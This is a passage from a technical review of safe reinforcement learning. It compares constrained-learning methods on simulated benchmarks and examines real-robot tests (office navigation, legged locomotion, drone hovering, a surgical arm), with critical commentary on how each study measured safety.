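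*CRAX* (2026), published in June, is the most recent of these comparisons. It measures how fast each method learns and how far its cost exceeds the budget over the whole of training. Unlike the cost rate, the second measure doesn't count safety cost below the budget, so an agent with a cost of 20 in every episode and a budget of 25 would have no violations.

The fastest learner overall was P3O, a version of PPO that adds a penalty when the estimated safety cost is over the limit. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest total violation on every task except Point Circle. On the humanoid's speed task, its average safety cost during training was more than twice the limit.

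On that task, every method met the limit at the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. This is a good result for a method that solves a constrained update, but it comes from a single task. Belouadah and colleagues, also in 2026, compared final policies and found that FOCOPS slightly exceeded the limit on a humanoid task.

Other recent comparisons have no clear winner. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that its method performed about as well as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three MuJoCo tasks. The researchers first removed some heavily tuned adjustments from OmniSafe's Lagrangian methods, including one that scales the objective according to the Lagrange multiplier. Stooke and colleagues had recommended a similar scaling to prevent very large updates. Such adjustments, rather than the basic rule for updating the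 multiplier, may therefore explain part of the success of Lagrangian methods in other comparisons.

The ranking may also change with the definition of safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero for all the methods it compares and reports the probability of safe behaviour as well as the return. A low average cost does not guarantee a high probability of safe behaviour, because an agent could keep its average low and still have one minor collision in most episodes. SGPC's average cost, for instance, was within the limit on every task, although some of its runs must have gone well over it.

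## Tests on real robots

Most groups that want a safe policy on a real robot train it in simulation and put only the finished version on the machine. Chow and colleagues trained a navigation policy this way, then used it to drive a 150-kilogram robot around an office. Their test shows that such a policy can work outside the simulator, but it doesn't measure how safe the robot was. A few other groups have let robots learn on real hardware. Of these robots, the one with the fewest falls had a separate recovery controller that took over in dangerous moments.

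### Navigating without a map

The task resembles the office robot's trip to its charging dock. A robot with two driven wheels has to get within 30 centimetres of a goal that is 5 to 10 metres away and out of sight. It has no map. Chow and colleagues give the policy 68 numbers at each step:

- the distance and direction to the goal (two numbers)
- how fast these two are changing (two numbers)
- the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 64 directions, from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser (64 numbers)

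The lidar covers 220 degrees and reaches 5 metres. The policy answers with two continuous actions, a forward speed and a turning speed.

Training used a simplified simulator that models the robot's motion but not the forces on it. The simulated robot chooses an action five times a second, and the simulator adds random noise to its observations and actions to imitate imperfect sensors and motors. A run lasts 100 steps, or 20 seconds. At its top speed of 7 km/h, the robot travels almost 40 centimetres between actions.

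The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal, so waiting 10 metres away costs 100 per step and waiting 1 metre away costs 1. The safety cost depends on the robot's speed during a collision:

$$d=\begin{cases}\text{speed}/T & \text{if the lidar shows an obstacle within the impact radius}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in a run. This rule allows the robot to brush lightly against a wall but strongly discourages ramming it. Chow and colleagues argue that the task therefore needs a budget for the whole run instead of a speed limit at every step.

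They describe the total as impact energy, but energy grows with the square of speed. A 150-kilogram robot has about 280 joules of kinetic energy at 7 km/h and 6 joules at 1 km/h. The faster collision has 49 times the energy but only seven times the safety cost, so the formula gives too little weight to the worst impacts. It also ignores the direction of the obstacle. Scraping along a wall adds about the same safety cost as driving into it at the same speed, and contact behind the robot, outside the lidar's field of view, adds none.

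### Results in the simulator

Chow and colleagues compared four methods: DDPG without a safety limit, DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier, and their own two versions, SDDPG (parameter projection) and SDDPG-a (action projection). They evaluated each on 100 runs with random starting points and goals. A run counted as a success if the robot got to the goal before its total safety cost reached the limit of 100.

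Both Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the other two. Unconstrained DDPG often got closer to the goal but more often exceeded the limit, which counts as failure. The Lagrangian version was sensitive to its initial settings, and its success rate was lower and more variable. On similar routes, it tended to zigzag and collide more, while SDDPG-a took a safer path.

All four methods ended training with an average safety cost above the limit. A method can still have a good success rate. For example, if nine runs each have a safety cost of 50 and a tenth has a safety cost of 700, nine of the ten can succeed even though the average is 115. Strictly speaking, none of the methods solved the problem, because the limit applies to the average.

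Chow and colleagues blame errors in the learned functions and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the limit was too strict. In the 2019 version, they add that keeping to a limit in real-world problems is harder than maximising return and usually takes much more data.

The strictness of the limit is hard to judge because the limit doesn't fit the printed formula. With the division by $T$, the total cost of a run is the robot's speed in collisions averaged over all 100 steps, so a robot with a top speed of about 2 metres per second could never get near the limit of 100. Without the division, the robot would reach the limit only by being in contact with obstacles for the whole run, at an average of 1 metre per second. The plotted costs are presumably in some other unit. They can still be used to rank the methods, but they don't show how often or how hard the robot hit things.

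Chow and colleagues then tested the trained policies in a building that was not used in training. The training area measured 22 by 18 metres and the new one 60 by 47 metres, about seven times the floor area. Both layouts came from plans of real office buildings. Goals were up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance to the goal grew, but both Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than unconstrained and Lagrangian DDPG and had a lower safety cost. This is useful evidence because a policy that had merely memorised the training floor would have failed.

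### Sixty trips through a real office

Chow and colleagues tested the SDDPG-a policy on a Fetch, a wheeled research robot. The robot drove 12 routes five times each, 500 metres in all, through narrow corridors and past people walking around the office. They report that it robustly avoided fixed obstacles and people who stepped into its path.

The robot wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor, which the simulator did not model. Several times it found no clear path and stayed where it was instead of squeezing past an obstacle. Chow and colleagues call this "precisely the safety behavior" they want. Stopping is better than colliding, but they don't say how long the robot waited or what got it moving again, and a safe robot would not be much use if it often stopped for long periods.

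Only SDDPG-a ran on the Fetch, so the test has no baseline and doesn't show whether Lagrangian DDPG, or even unconstrained DDPG, would have managed the same 60 trips. There is also no table of collisions or safety cost. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because a robot that hits something on 5% of its trips has about a 5% chance of completing 60 trips without a collision.

More importantly, the robot did not learn in the office. Chow and colleagues write that safety during training is critical because data is limited and intermediate policies are run on the robot to collect more. Yet they report no experiment in which the robot was trained this way. The main advantage they claim over the Lagrangian method is that each policy during training is nearly safe, and they tested this only in simulation.

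### Other policies trained in simulation

Later work on legged robots has mostly followed the same route from simulator to machine, and some of it gives up the goal of safe training. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They write that safe exploration is not important when the robot trains in a simulator, and they use constraints to save engineering work instead. A typical walking policy needs ten or more reward terms, many of which only discourage overloaded joints or an ugly gait, and tuning their weights can take months. An engineer can read a constraint such as a joint's speed limit from the robot's specification.

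Kim and colleagues used more than ten constraints, so they needed only three reward terms and had to adjust only one weight. Their method is a policy gradient with a logarithmic barrier, as in LBPO. The barrier works only while the policy is within the constraint limits, so they set the limits during training according to how well the current policy does. They report robust walking on difficult terrain in simulation and on the real robots.

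Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, simplified this further. Their method has no Lagrange multiplier and no safety critic. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, training treats the run as if it might end there, with probability

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\max(0,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot violates constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. The simulated robot keeps walking, but PPO multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by $1-\delta$.

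Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, so its expected return is 100. With $p_i=0.25$, a violation half as large as the recent maximum gives $\delta=0.125$ and lowers the expected return by 12.5. If all rewards were ten times larger, it would lower the return by 125. The penalty scales with the rewards automatically, whereas Stooke and colleagues had to rescale gradients to get this effect with a Lagrange multiplier. The drawback is that an engineer can make a constraint stricter by raising $p_i$ but can't set a budget, such as at most five violations per run.

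Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraints. For the most dangerous violations, such as a knee hitting the ground, $p_i$ was 1. For the others it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot room to explore. On flat ground in simulation, over four training runs, the results were:

| Method | Return | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
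| A version of P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| All constraints with $p_i=1$ | 0 | – |
| Certain termination at any violation | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, the robot learned nothing. With dozens of constraints, an untrained policy almost always violates at least one, so it rarely collects a reward.

The policy then ran on a real Solo-12, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. The robot climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. Cameras around the room tracked its position, and a computer looked up the ground height on a map of the obstacle course, so the robot did not sense the terrain itself. The violation rates in the table come from the simulator, so they don't show how often the real motors exceeded their limits on the stairs.

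*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies constrained learning to Bolt, a two-legged robot that is unstable because it walks on point feet.

A small drone provides the clearest hardware figures. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in simulation to keep a 28-gram Crazyflie hovering at a height of 1.5 metres. The safety cost counts each time step on which roll, pitch or yaw exceeds 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), separately for each angle, with a limit of 50. (The printed formula charges for angles below 0.2, which must be a slip.)

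Their method uses two networks. The first proposes an action and learns only from the reward. The second adds a correction to that action and learns to keep both the correction and the expected safety cost small, with a Lagrange multiplier weighting the safety cost. The correction resembles the one learned in FAITH.

In five test flights on the real drone, the average number of violations was:

| Method | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Total |
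|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a limit | 72.8 | 74.4 | 95.0 | 242.2 |
| Safety modulator | 20.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 | 47.8 |

The constrained policy cut violations by 80% and met the limit of 50 on average. The totals varied by about 4.4 between flights, so one or two of the five flights probably exceeded the limit. Qi and colleagues also trained a Lagrangian version of SAC, but it failed to learn the task in simulation, so on hardware they compared their method only with one that ignores safety. Hovering in place is also much easier than crossing an office full of people.

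### Learning on the robot

All these policies finished training before they controlled a real robot. Training on the robot itself avoids the mismatch that made the Fetch wobble, but then every training mistake happens on the physical robot.

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in its 2018 account of a four-legged robot that learned to walk without any simulation, names two remaining problems: people had to reset the robot by hand between attempts, and there was no safety layer that would allow the same approach on bigger machines. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, worked on both. Their robot was a Minitaur, which weighs 7 kilograms and has eight motors. It learned with a Lagrangian version of SAC, under a limit on how far its body could tilt:

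$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big)\big]\ge0$$

The minimum is the robot's remaining margin before it tilts too far. The constraint discourages tilting too far but doesn't forbid it, because the limit applies to the expected margin. A moment at 10 degrees of pitch (a margin of at most 5) can offset a moment at 20 degrees (a margin of −5).

To keep the robot inside its training area, Ha and colleagues had it learn to walk in different directions within the same training run. The robot practised walking forwards when the centre of the area was in front of it and backwards when the centre was behind it. When it fell, a hand-designed controller stood it up again. On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets after the robot got stuck in a corner, whereas the earlier system had needed hundreds of resets.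 The robot also learned to walk on a soft mattress and on rubber doormats with crevices, both hard to simulate, with 20 to 30 manual resets.

These numbers count human interventions, not falls, and a robot that stands up by itself after a fall needs no intervention. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in separate simulated experiments, where the robot fell about 40 times during training with their method and over 100 times with SAC without a safety term. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls than their adjustable penalty, but finding that weight on a real robot would take extra training runs. On the real Minitaur, the scheduling of directions, the stand-up controller and the safety constraint together produced the improvement over the earlier system, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

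Faster learning also gives a robot less time to damage itself. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that legged robots learned to walk on grass, loose ground, forest trails and mattresses in about 20 minutes. The researchers used standard actor-critic algorithms and careful regularisation.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) separates the two goals completely. A task policy learns only from the reward. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the proposed action will lead to a future violation, and a recovery policy acts instead when this estimate is above a threshold. The task policy trains on the actions it proposed and the outcomes that followed, even when the recovery policy acted, so the switch is effectively part of its environment.

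The test used the arm of a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles, guided only by camera images. The discount factor for risk was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in $k$ steps therefore has an estimated risk of $0.55^k$, which is just above the threshold at five steps and below it at six. With a correct critic, the recovery policy would take over no more than five steps before a collision.

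Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their method, a Lagrangian version of SAC, and unconstrained SAC three times each on the real arm. They report that their method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times better than the next best method's. In the plots of separate runs, their method generally had more successes and fewer violations.

In most of the simulated tasks where it still had violations, the recovery policy was usually already in control when they happened, so the safety critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or didn't work. On the real arm, the recovery policy was never active when a violation happened, because the critic had failed to detect the danger each time. A better recovery policy would not have prevented those violations, so errors in the safety critic are again the main weakness.

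The critic also had to learn from collisions before the training in which violations were counted. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the arm towards obstacles and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them with a violation. These collisions took place under controlled conditions, and the Lagrangian method received the same data, but the comparison leaves out these real contacts. Collecting such data is acceptable with a surgical research arm and plastic obstacles, but it would not be with a 150-kilogram robot and office workers.

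Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, replaced the learned critic with rules and a model of the robot's motion. They used a Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot. A recovery controller took over when the body was too high or too low, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. In simulation, the controller returned control to the learning policy only when the model predicted that the policy would avoid these states for a number of steps.

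The learning policy chose features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency, and a conventional controller computed the motor torques. This leaves far less room for dangerous exploration than if the policy set all 12 torques itself.

The table compares training on the real A1 with training on the real Minitaur:

| Robot and task | Training time | Problems during training |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, flat ground | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets in three runs |
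| Minitaur, mattress | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 manual resets |
| Minitaur, doormats | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 manual resets |
| A1, low-energy walking | 45 minutes | No falls |
| A1, walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | No falls |
| A1, balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 falls |

The A1 made progress on each task. It used 34% less energy than with its normal trot, placed its feet 41% closer together, and made up to four jumps on two legs, compared with two for a policy trained only in simulation. It also came to rely less on the recovery controller, whose share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero in low-energy walking. On two legs, that share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls there reflects the recovery controller more than the learned policy.

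Yang and colleagues say that the methods without a recovery policy could not collect ten attempts without a fall, the number needed for a single update. Recovery RL avoided falls when the A1 learned to walk with its feet close together, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps before the first update, which left the learning policy little practice. With the rules, the figure was 6.8%. Yang and colleagues think Recovery RL's critic was too cautious because it had learned in simulation from a policy that broke the limits on purpose.

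Yang and colleagues simplified their method for the test on the real A1 robot. Looking ahead with the model took too much computing time, so the recovery controller kept control for one second instead. In simulation, on the task with close feet, the robot fell 551 times without look-ahead, 335 times with a look-ahead of ten steps, and 204 times with twenty. For the real robot, they also replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, because the conventional controller worked better on the hardware.

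Yang and colleagues chose the final thresholds by running a random policy on the real robot until they found values that prevented falls. The count of falls excludes any from this stage, just as the surgical arm's collision count excludes the deliberate collisions.
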